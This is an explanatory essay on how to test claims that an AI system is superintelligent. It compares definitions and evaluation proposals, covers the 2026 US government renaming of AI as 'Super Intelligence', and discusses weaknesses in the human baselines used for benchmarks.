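# How to judge whether an AI system is superintelligent

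## What superintelligence means and why the label is not evidence

Superintelligence is intellectual ability far beyond that of humans in almost all domains of interest. Definitions differ on which humans a system must exceed, and by how much. The word usually refers to artificial systems, although an enhanced brain or a very well organised group of people could in principle qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, which an AI system meets if it is about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. In September 2026 the US government made "Super Intelligence" its official name for AI of every kind, so a system can now have that name without having the ability.

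### Language models and benchmarks

Most of the current argument is about language models. A language model is a program that developers train first to predict the next piece of text. The training text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each point the program assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. If the text runs "The capital of Mongolia is", a program that gives "Ulaanbaatar" a high probability makes a smaller error than one that divides the probability among many cities. After training on trillions of tokens, the program can continue almost any text, including a question that needs an answer.

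Developers usually train the model further. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers shift the model towards the kind that people preferred. The model also attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known answer or a piece of code that must pass tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. (The common charge that a language model merely models human text statistically fits the prediction stage better than this later one.)

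Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule and often an answer key. A well-known example is MMLU, released by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2020. It has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, so random guessing scores about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that people hired online scored about 35%, and estimated that specialists, each answering in their own field, would score about 90%. A model that scored 60% would therefore be well above the people hired online but well below the estimate for specialists. No one is a specialist in all 57 subjects, so the 90% estimate is for a group of specialists rather than any one person.

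### Narrow and general ability

Machines have long outperformed people at particular tasks, as pocket calculators do at arithmetic. Two systems from the AI company DeepMind are more interesting cases because their tasks had seemed to need expert judgement or years of laboratory work.

AlphaGo learned the board game Go from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won all hundred games against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. No unaided person can do this, so the organisers of a 2020 competition compared its predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Many of the predictions came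 close to the accuracy of the measurements.

Both systems have narrow superhuman ability, meaning that they outdo every human in one domain and have nothing comparable elsewhere. They were also easy to judge, because a Go game has a winner, a predicted protein shape can be checked against a measured one, and everyone agrees where each domain ends. A language model will attempt contracts, proofs, diagnoses and poems. This breadth raises the question of general superiority, which never arose for AlphaGo. That question is much harder to settle because it covers so many kinds of task, some of which have no agreed method of scoring.

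### From Good's machine to Bostrom's definition

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and argued that it would lead to what he called an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

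Read literally, Good's definition is very strict. It compares the machine with the cleverest person in each activity, and because it covers "all" activities, the claim fails if one person keeps up in just one of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened the definition. In a 1998 paper he described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he defined it as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Most later writers start from this definition. "Virtually all" allows a few exceptions, and "of interest" excludes trivial domains. The looser wording is also vaguer. Bostrom gave no number for "greatly" (others have since proposed numerical thresholds), and he changed the comparison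 from the best human brains to "humans". The definition still requires breadth. Bostrom pointed out that a chess program is not a superintelligence, however well it plays, because it is clever only at chess.

Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and he said explicitly that his definition leaves open how the system works and whether it is conscious. Showing that a language model feels nothing would therefore not refute the claim that it is superintelligent, and a model's fluent talk about its own feelings does not support the claim. Someone may reasonably hold that real intelligence requires consciousness, but they are using a different definition, and no performance test can decide between the two.

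He also allowed that a system could be superior in different ways. It might do everything a human mind can do but much faster, consist of many lesser minds that together outperform any existing group, or think better at the same speed. A thousand cooperating copies of a mediocre model could therefore count in principle, so anyone who claims superintelligence needs to say whether they mean one copy or all thousand together.

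### Ability, goal and name

People now use "superintelligence" in at least three ways. Some use it to describe a system's ability, which is a claim about performance that may be false. Companies use it for something they hope to build. Others use it to refer to AI technology in general, regardless of how well a system performs.

Some companies use "superintelligence" to name a goal. Meta had publicly described a vision of "personal superintelligence" by July 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump's Order* (2026), and set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs the same year. The computer scientist Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded a startup named Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $30 billion in early 2025 although it had no product. Naming a company or division after a goal does not show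 that the goal has been reached. If anything, it suggests that superintelligence does not exist yet, though investors and customers may not always interpret the name that way.

President Donald Trump is mostly responsible for the use of "super intelligence" as a general name for AI. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the term AI made the technology sound fake, and he proposed "super intelligence" instead. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between that name and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that "super intelligence" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order Trump signed a week after the speech cited no other consultation.

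In that order, Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, Trump directed federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. The order gives SI the definition that federal law already gave AI, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and programs that recommend films meet this definition.

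The order's preamble does include statements about ability, such as the assertion that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people began to speak of artificial intelligence (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The computer scientist John McCarthy used that term in a 1955 workshop proposal, so the preamble is comparing today's technologies with what people expected seventy years ago. That comparison doesn't establish whether the systems are more capable than people, and nothing in the preamble limits which systems count as SI.

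A more demanding definition may still come. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, ending on 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and recommend whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. News reports had mentioned no finished draft by early December, though Kratsios could have submitted one without publicity. On 6 December, Giella still gave the borrowed wording as the definition of SI.

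Federal agencies mix the terms "Super Intelligence" and "AI". Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, calls it the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". When a telecommunications failure grounded flights across the United States on 13 November, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be to blame, and Mullin replied that "we call it 'SI' around here". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, thought Mullin was almost joking,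 but Mullin was still using the term for a possible cause of a network failure. In federal documents written since October 2026, "SI" means "AI" for practical purposes.

### What the companies' change of wording shows

Several companies followed the government in using the new name, but the circumstances suggest that their choice is not stronger evidence, even though they know their own systems. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that some AI company representatives, when asked about the name, said off the record that they planned to use "SI" when meeting the president and working with the federal government. Others did not expect it to spread beyond those settings. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AI" by mistake at the White House event, then corrected himself: "I am going to get good at this." In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents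 thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term, and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" an enemy. Within hours Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, announced that its AIForce would become SIForce (InternetUA, *Керівники технокомпаній підтримали пропозицію Трампа* ["Tech executives backed Trump's proposal"], 2026). Elon Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Neither article attributes the name changes to a new test result.

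The third-quarter financial reports are more informative, because they show the same company using both words for the same products. In the Korean article *"AI 대신 SI"* ("SI instead of AI"), Moon Young-soo (2026) reported that Microsoft kept "AI" in its earnings announcement but used "SI" eight times in its letter to shareholders. SpaceX switched to "SI" in its quarterly report, while Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, stayed with "AI". On a call with Tesla's investors, Musk said that the company's humanoid robot was not yet really using any advanced AI or SI, as if the two were interchangeable. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) relayed a social media claim that Microsoft had dropped "AI" from its earnings release too. Moon's account is more specific and probably more accurate, but on either account Microsoft changed its wording, and nobody supposes that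 its models improved between one document and the next.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. An agency that follows the order will call a system SI whether it is a spam filter or better at mathematics than any human. Someone who gave a system one chance in ten of being superintelligent should therefore still give it one in ten after reading the label. The argument is slightly weaker for companies, because a firm with an extraordinary system might in theory be more eager to use the word. But political pressure and marketing explain the timing well enough that a company's use of the word is only weak evidence of its system's ability.

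### A claim that superhuman intelligence is already here

Some people do use such words to describe ability. In July 2026 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, claimed that superhuman intelligence had already arrived. He said this about two months before Trump's order, so the renaming cannot account for it. Achiam's position lends his claim some credibility, because people inside a leading developer see systems before the public does, but they also have an interest in how the public regards those systems, which weakens it. A system can also be superhuman in only one domain, as a calculator is at arithmetic, so Achiam's claim amounts to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense only if it covers virtually all domains.

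In Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*, Amanda Caswell (2026) objected that calling something "super" does not make it so, and that people should expect evidence before they accept the label. She was criticizing the rebranding, but her objection applies just as well to a sincere claim like Achiam's. It puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, which seems right when the claim covers nearly every intellectual domain, but it does not show that the claim is false.

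Evidence alone would not settle the dispute, because the people involved set very different thresholds for superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon. Giella quotes him describing a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A system could meet Achiam's standard and still fall far short of that. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to reserve the term "SI" for a language model that is near or past "the high bar of super intelligence", but he did not say where that bar is.

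### The steps of a sound judgement

A judgement that could persuade someone who doubts the claim has to follow five steps in order. Suppose a developer announces that its model is superintelligent and offers a very high score on a medical diagnosis test as proof.

1. State the claim. The developer should name the version of the model, the tools and computing time it may use, the domains the claim covers, and a result that would make the developer withdraw it. A test of diagnosis can support a claim about diagnosis. A claim of superintelligence needs many more domains, and the developer should list them before testing begins.
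2. Choose the comparison. The model might face average adults, single specialists or a hospital team that can confer and look things up. If the developer chooses after seeing the scores, it can always pick the group that its model happened to beat.
3. Score the answers. This is straightforward when a later biopsy settles what the patient had. It is much harder when the only key is the opinion of the doctors whom the model is supposed to surpass, because a model that was right where they were wrong would lose marks for it.
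4. Exclude other explanations of a good score. The cases may have been in the model's training data, a person may have helped, or the developer may have run the test forty times and published the best run.
5. Weigh the whole. Strong results in medicine and mathematics do not cancel a failure at planning or at judging people, because the claim is about nearly all domains. Nor does one silly mistake refute it, since experts make those too. What counts is how large and how reliable the advantage is in each domain, and how many of the domains on the original list the tests have reached.

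## Turning the definition into a claim that can be tested

Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligent system "greatly exceeds" humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Nobody can test a developer's claim to have built such a system until the developer specifies which humans to compare it with, in which domains, by what margin it must exceed them, and what time, money and tools each side gets.

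People most often forget to specify the time and tools allowed. Suppose a system answers 85% of a set of legal questions correctly. Lawyers with five minutes per question and no library answer 60%, and the same lawyers answer 90% when they have an afternoon and a legal database. Whether the system is ahead depends on the lawyers' time and tools, which Bostrom's definition doesn't mention. The system's own tools matter too. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that a system be tested as a whole, including its built-in tools. They concede that its measured intelligence then depends on the software around the model, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator.

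A developer can also skew the result by choosing how to divide the domains. A system might beat everyone at mathematics and programming but be poor at judging people. If the list splits mathematics and programming into 19 subfields and has one entry for social judgement, the system is superior in 95% of domains. If each of the three subjects has one entry, it is superior in 67%.

Several researchers have proposed stricter definitions. They make these choices very differently, and most of them leave at least one open.

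### Comparing a system with individuals

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate AI systems by performance and generality. Above the lowest levels, they measure performance as a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. They also class each system as narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

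Level 5, "Superhuman", is for systems that outperform 100% of humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the top of the table, where a general system at Level 5 is labeled "Artificial Superintelligence" and marked "not yet achieved".

This is clearer than Bostrom's wording about which humans to compare against, but it is weaker in two other ways. Morris and colleagues base a system's rating on its minimum performance over *most* tasks. Read literally, this means a system could reach Level 5 by being superhuman at 60% of tasks and mediocre at the rest, which falls well short of "virtually all". Level 5 also doesn't require a system to outperform humans by any particular margin. Percentiles stop at the best human, so a system that barely beats the world's best specialists gets the same rating as one that far surpasses them.

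Showing that a system outperforms 100% of humans is also hard, because nobody can test everyone. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in their human sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The best person in a random sample of 1,000 adults is typically about a one-in-a-thousand performer, and the world has more than five billion adults, so several million people are probably at least as good. Testing recognised specialists instead of random adults narrows the gap between the best person tested and the best in the world, but probably doesn't close it.

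*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the two-way split between narrow and general and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse they are. This matters for superintelligence because disputes are likely to be about systems that are superhuman in most domains and ordinary in a few. With only two categories, an evaluator has to call such a system either narrow, which seems absurd, or fully general, which hides the gaps.

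*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out to expose gaps in an AI system's abilities. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from a long-standing psychological theory of human abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each counts for 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received all ten points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

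The score cannot detect superintelligence because it stops at 100%. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a later system that settled famous open problems would get the same ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and add no test for it. Their method is more useful as a check on breadth. They warn that an AI could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, and that this kind of amnesia would severely limit it. They therefore recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total.

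Forecasters need exact definitions because someone must eventually decide who was right. casens (2021) posted a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, about the time between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Under its rules, a superintelligent AI can perform any task that humans could perform in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each domain. Examples include preparing food, providing psychotherapy, playing professional sport and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AI may design specialised sub-agents, such as a robot that can play football but not perform surgery, and it has up to seven days to learn or invent what a task requires.

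These rules are far stricter than Bostrom's definition about domains, since a system that could prove any theorem would still fail if it couldn't build a competent football robot within a week. They are more lenient about the margin, since a system that equalled the best human at everything would pass, while Bostrom's definition requires it to greatly exceed them. The rules are detailed, but the final judgement is still informal because it depends on widespread media and historical consensus.

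In late October 2025, the forecasters' estimate for this question was 32.6 months. Their estimate for a related question about a "superintelligent oracle", a system that only has to answer questions, was 22.4 months. The ten-month gap is consistent with physical tasks taking longer, but it may be noise, because the oracle forecast ranged from about 5 to 159 months.

### Comparing a system with whole research fields

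Comparing an AI system with one person sets a low bar, because the system's owner can copy it and because groups do most of the hardest intellectual work. A system could outperform every individual physicist and still contribute less than physicists do together. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) therefore defines superintelligence as far surpassing human abilities in all domains and outperforming collective human expertise. The advantage may be in generality, quality, speed or some other measure, so a system could qualify by producing work no better than that of human groups but much faster.

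*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors are mostly at Google DeepMind, made the group comparison much more specific. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. At a minimum, the system must reliably beat hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology, textbooks and other cultural artifacts of 2010. It must also be at least ten times faster. A group of 20,000 would spend 200,000 working years on the problem, and the system would have at most one calendar year.

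Genewein and colleagues limit the human experts to technology from a fixed date because better tools make people more capable. If the experts could use any technology, including technology they had yet to invent, they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine could then count as better than humans. Setting the date at 2010 prevents this as long as the experts couldn't build a superintelligence within their ten years, and Genewein and colleagues judge that they couldn't.

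The date doesn't remove every such difficulty. Real researchers went from 2010 technology to a superhuman Go program within six years, so a large group of experts with a decade to work on Go could presumably build one too. The machine would then have to beat the group's program instead of its best player. The tools a group might invent matter less for writing a novel or negotiating a treaty. Anyone who applies the definition has to decide, for each domain, which of the group's inventions count as human performance.

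The definition limits the system's time but not its computing costs, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies. That is reasonable for deciding what a system can do at all, but a system could meet the definition and still be too expensive for anyone to use.

Nobody can run this contest, because no one will pay 20,000 experts to work for ten years with obsolete equipment. Evaluators could instead use problems that a large field worked on for a decade or more without solving. If a system solves one within a year, that is evidence for the claim, at least in that field. A failure is much weaker evidence against the claim, because the human group failed too and the problem may be impossible. Problems the field did solve would be a fairer test, but their solutions are probably in the system's training data.

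Genewein and colleagues also describe a stricter alternative, "human obsolescence". A system meets it if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. People who cannot outperform a system may still improve its work, for instance by noticing a wrong assumption, so a system could pass the 2010 test and fail this one. The stricter test becomes even harder to pass if people can use AI to extend their own abilities well into the superintelligent range.

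The alternative has the practical advantage that a small version is easy to run. Researchers could give one copy of the system a set of problems, give a second copy the same problems and the help of five specialists, and compare the results. The problems would have to be hard, because specialists may add nothing to easy work even if the system isn't superintelligent, just as a mathematician adds nothing to a calculator's multiplication. The specialists would also need enough time to understand the system's work, or they might add nothing because they deferred to it. Genewein and colleagues prefer their first definition, partly because the word "obsolescence" could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could no longer improve a system's thinking, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

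### Scoring every computable task

All these proposals depend on a human choice of tasks and opponents. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, tried to avoid this in 2007 with a measure that covers every task a computer could in principle present. Their score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which chooses the actions. Each $\mu$ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sign $\Sigma$ means adding up the results over all environments, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the total.

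The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments much more weight than complex ones. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Raising the expected reward from 0.500 to 0.501 in the simpler environment therefore adds slightly more to the total than raising it from 0 to the maximum of 1 in the more complex one. Activities people care about, such as medicine or law, would need very long programs, so any single one hardly affects the score.

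Nobody can compute the score. The sum has infinitely many terms, and even one weight may be impossible to establish. Finding a program that produces an environment shows that $K(\mu)$ is at most that program's length. To prove that the program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can determine which of those will eventually finish running. The weights also depend on the programming language in which one measures length.

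Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, is incomputable too, so real systems can only approximate it. AIXI is also a learning procedure. The fair comparison would be with the whole process of building and training a language model, since a finished model has already learned from data that AIXI hasn't seen. Genewein and colleagues use the score mainly to support the view that intelligence lies on a continuum with plenty of room above the human level. The score has no natural point at which superintelligence begins, and the threshold can't be set at, say, ten times the human score, because the human score is incomputable as well. Genewein and colleagues mention restricting the sum to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make the score more relevant, but it would bring back the choice of domains that Legg and Hutter had avoided.

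### A criterion with numbers

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) specifies all four choices in a form that evaluators could apply. The title refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by energy use. On Chojecki's scale, AAI-4 is full AGI and AAI-5 is superintelligence. The AI system competes against teams of human experts or the best existing automated systems, under identical constraints and price caps. Tasks are grouped into families, and each answer receives a quality score between 0 and 1.

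For each family $F$, Chojecki calculates a standardised margin:

$$m(F) = \frac{\bar q_A - \bar q_H}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The numerator is the AI's average quality minus the experts' average. The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how far the average lead might be off because the family contains a limited number of tasks. In it, $s$ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, which measures how much the AI's lead varies across tasks, and $n$ is the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2, meaning that the lead is twice its standard error. Two systems of equal ability would rarely differ by that much through luck.

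Coverage is the share of families in which the system reaches the threshold. It must be at least 0.95, so 19 of 20 families would be enough. But the same gate requires the system to reach the threshold in *every* family, which makes coverage 1. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the 0.95 "as a reminder", although his later proof that a self-improving system eventually reaches AAI-5 relies on 95% of families. An evaluator would have to choose one version before testing, since a single weak family could decide the result.

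The more serious problem is that the margin measures confidence in a lead, not its size. Suppose the experts average 0.80 on a family of 400 tasks, the AI averages 0.81, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√400 = 0.005. The lead of 0.01 is exactly twice that, so the system passes. It is very probably better than the experts on such tasks, but hardly anyone would say it greatly exceeds them.

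Adding tasks makes this problem worse by letting even smaller leads pass. With 40,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.0005, and a lead of 0.001 is enough. In a small family of tasks, even a large lead can fail. If the AI leads by 0.2 on five tasks and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the system fails even though its lead is twenty times the 0.01 that passed.

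The evaluator can fix this by naming a minimum lead in advance and subtracting it from the measured lead before dividing. With a minimum of 0.10, the system in the 400-task example would need a measured lead of 0.11. The tasks must also be hard enough to leave room for such a lead, because no system can beat experts who average 0.97 by more than 0.03.

AAI-5 has five further gates:

- The system's rate of self-improvement, meaning how much capability it gains per unit of resources it spends, must be steady or rising in at least 80% of families and must not fall sharply in the others.
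- It must score at least 0.9 for coordinating several copies of itself and for the accuracy of the probabilities it states. A robot must also score 0.9 for reliable and safe physical action.
- It must score at least 0.9 for the amount of good work it delivers per dollar.
- It must keep adding new tools and revising itself. Evaluators check this by disabling a new tool to see whether the gain disappears.
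- Its overall score must be two fixed steps above its score at AAI-4. In one version each step divides the distance to a perfect score by about 2.7, so a system that had 0.90 would need almost 0.99.

The step requirement partly makes up for the missing minimum lead, since a system near 0.99 on a demanding overall index is probably far ahead somewhere. But several gates cover things that Bostrom's definition leaves out. If a developer, for safety reasons, stopped a system from modifying itself, the system could fail the self-improvement gate even if it outthought every team of experts on Earth. A slow and very expensive superintelligence would fail on cost.

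Chojecki changed how he used the levels just sixteen days later. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) lists example levels that end at AAI-4, which it describes as a behavioural analogue of "superintelligent" performance. The later version also has a useful stricter rule. It scores a system in each family by its worst set of tests, so a developer can't hide a poor result by averaging it with good ones.

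### One imagined system, several verdicts

The proposals make the four choices as follows.

| Proposal | Humans | Domains | Margin | Time, money and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Every individual | Most non-physical tasks | Any lead | No fixed limits |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI only | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | None; the score stops at 100% | Speed is one of the ten abilities |
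| casens | The best person in each domain | Any task humans could do in 2021, including physical ones | None; equality is enough | Seven days to acquire an ability |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all | A reliable lead in a tenth of the time | Ten years and 2010 technology for the humans; no cost limit for the system |
| Chojecki, AAI-5 | Expert teams or the best automated systems | At least 95% of task families, or all of them | Two standard errors | Identical constraints and price caps |

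Imagine a language model whose developer tests it on 20 families of 400 tasks each, against teams of five specialists and the best individuals the developer can find. In 19 families, the model beats every individual. It also beats the teams by an average of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its standardised margin is 5. The last family consists of month-long projects, and the model does badly on them because it remembers nothing from one session to the next. It can learn a new skill within a session, but its developer doesn't allow it to modify itself.

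If the individuals tested can stand in for all of humanity, this model reaches Morris and colleagues' Level 5, Artificial Superintelligence, because it outperforms those individuals on most tasks and can learn new skills. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, it might get full marks in nine domains and nothing for long-term memory storage. Its total would then be 90%, which is too low to count as AGI.

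The system's coverage on Chojecki's scale is exactly 0.95, which satisfies one reading of the rule but not the other. It fails AAI-5 on either reading because it cannot improve itself. It fails the Metaculus rules on physical tasks such as cooking dinner, unless it can design a robot cook within a week. Beating teams of five is almost no evidence that it could beat a research field with a decade to work, so the claim is unproven on Genewein and colleagues' main definition. It clearly fails their stricter alternative, since a person who kept notes between sessions would improve its month-long projects.

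Even if everyone in this dispute agreed on all the test results, they would still disagree about how much one serious gap matters and which humans the system should be tested against. More testing would not settle either point.

The developer could make the claim much better by stating the choices in it. For example, it could claim that this version of the model, with web access, one day and $1,000 of computing per task, will beat teams of five specialists who have a week, the same web access and the same budget. It would also name the 20 families and promise to withdraw the claim if the model fell short in more than one of them.

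It would also have to name the minimum lead. The model's imagined lead of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.01, so it passes if the minimum is 0.03, which is two standard errors below the lead, and fails if the minimum is 0.04, which is only one below. One way to avoid an arbitrary minimum is to base it on differences among people. If ordinary specialists average 0.60 on these tasks and the best teams average 0.80, "greatly exceeds" could reasonably mean leading the best teams by another 0.20. The model is better than the specialists, but it doesn't meet that standard.

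## Choosing the people to compare the system with

To test a claim that a system beats "teams of five specialists", an evaluator must first give real specialists the same test. Their score is the human baseline. An evaluator who recruits the wrong people, pays them badly or gives them too little time will get a low baseline, which will make a mediocre system look superhuman. Low baselines have already led to doubtful claims of superhuman performance in language comprehension and video games.

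### Early claims about language

SuperGLUE, released in 2019, is a set of ten tasks that test understanding of English, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a short passage. Within a few years several systems scored above its human baseline, and some researchers called them superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from. The leading systems outscored people on six of the ten tasks, but much of the comparison was unfair to the people.

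On seven tasks, people answered only part of the test, while the systems answered all of it. The most extreme case was BoolQ, a yes-or-no task, where people answered 100 of 3,245 questions. They got 89.0% right, and the best of five leading systems got 92.4%. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points. The system's lead was barely larger than that, so people might have scored higher than the system on a different 100 questions.

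Pay also varied widely. The 2,257 online workers who set the human score for ReCoRD, a reading task, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while workers on six other tasks earned $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay helps explain the systems' large lead over humans on ReCoRD. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the task with better-paid workers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

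The scoring could also count against people. In the first version of SQuAD, another reading benchmark, workers marked the phrase in a passage that answered a question. One worker's phrase served as the human answer and was scored against the other workers' phrases. Under the strictest scoring rule, one extra word made an answer wrong. The best system led by 8.3 points under that rule, and some of the lead probably reflects disagreement about where a phrase ends. Several SuperGLUE answer keys also contained plain errors.

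Training data, meanwhile, helped the systems. The accuracy of one system, BART, on the WebQuestions question set fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. The benchmarks were also limited to tasks that a program can mark, which excludes much of what people do with language.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that the systems they studied performed at a superhuman level or that people were still better. Those systems were far weaker than today's, but the same faults would make a comparison with a system of any strength unreliable.

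### Ordinary players and record holders

Atari games seem easier to judge, because the game itself keeps score. Researchers usually convert the points into a human-normalised score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{G_{\text{agent}} - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{human}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

$G_{\text{agent}}$ is the program's average score in a game, $G_{\text{random}}$ is the score from pressing buttons at random, and $G_{\text{human}}$ is the human baseline. A result of 100% means the program equals the baseline. In DeepMind's 2015 study, the baseline came from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. In 2020 another DeepMind program, Agent57, beat the standard baseline in all 57 games of the usual set.

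Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, argued that the tester's score was far too low a baseline and used the human world record instead. Suppose random play earns 200 points in some game, the tester 2,200 and the record holder 100,200. Counting only points above random play, a program that earns 4,200 scores 200% against the tester and 4% against the record. Agent57 averaged about 126% across the 57 games even when measured against the records, but huge scores in a few games can lift an average above 100% while the program trails the record in many others. Fan judged that the leading programs were still far from superhuman.

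The record scale is also biased, because Fan compared the program's average run with a world record, which is the best run anyone has managed. A fairer comparison would use the record holder's average, or the program's best result from a similar number of attempts.

Fan also objected that Agent57 had trained on 100 billion frames, equivalent to 52.7 years of continuous play, which is more practice than any record holder has had. This is a good objection to a claim that the program learns better than people, but it doesn't affect whether the trained program plays better.

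### Recruiting people and setting conditions

Burnell and colleagues recommend a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a claim about AGI but contains too few specialists to test a claim of superintelligence. For that claim, the evaluator should recruit specialists separately for each domain before seeing the system's scores, and choose them by evidence other than the test itself, such as publications or competition results. Declerck and colleagues add that people need proper training and pay, to match the effort developers put into improving a system. They also recommend publishing each person's answers, which would let others find the best individual instead of relying on an average.

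Even with the right people, small details of the test can change whether people or AI models score higher. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people and 20 AI models on questions about images. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of the models beat them. When they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only six models beat them. On a subset of the questions, human accuracy was 16 to 21 percentage points lower with the original set of up to five answer options than with two.

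Most published baselines leave out such details. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Of these, 52 gave no human score, another 28 gave a score but not the number of participants, and only one paper stated a time limit.

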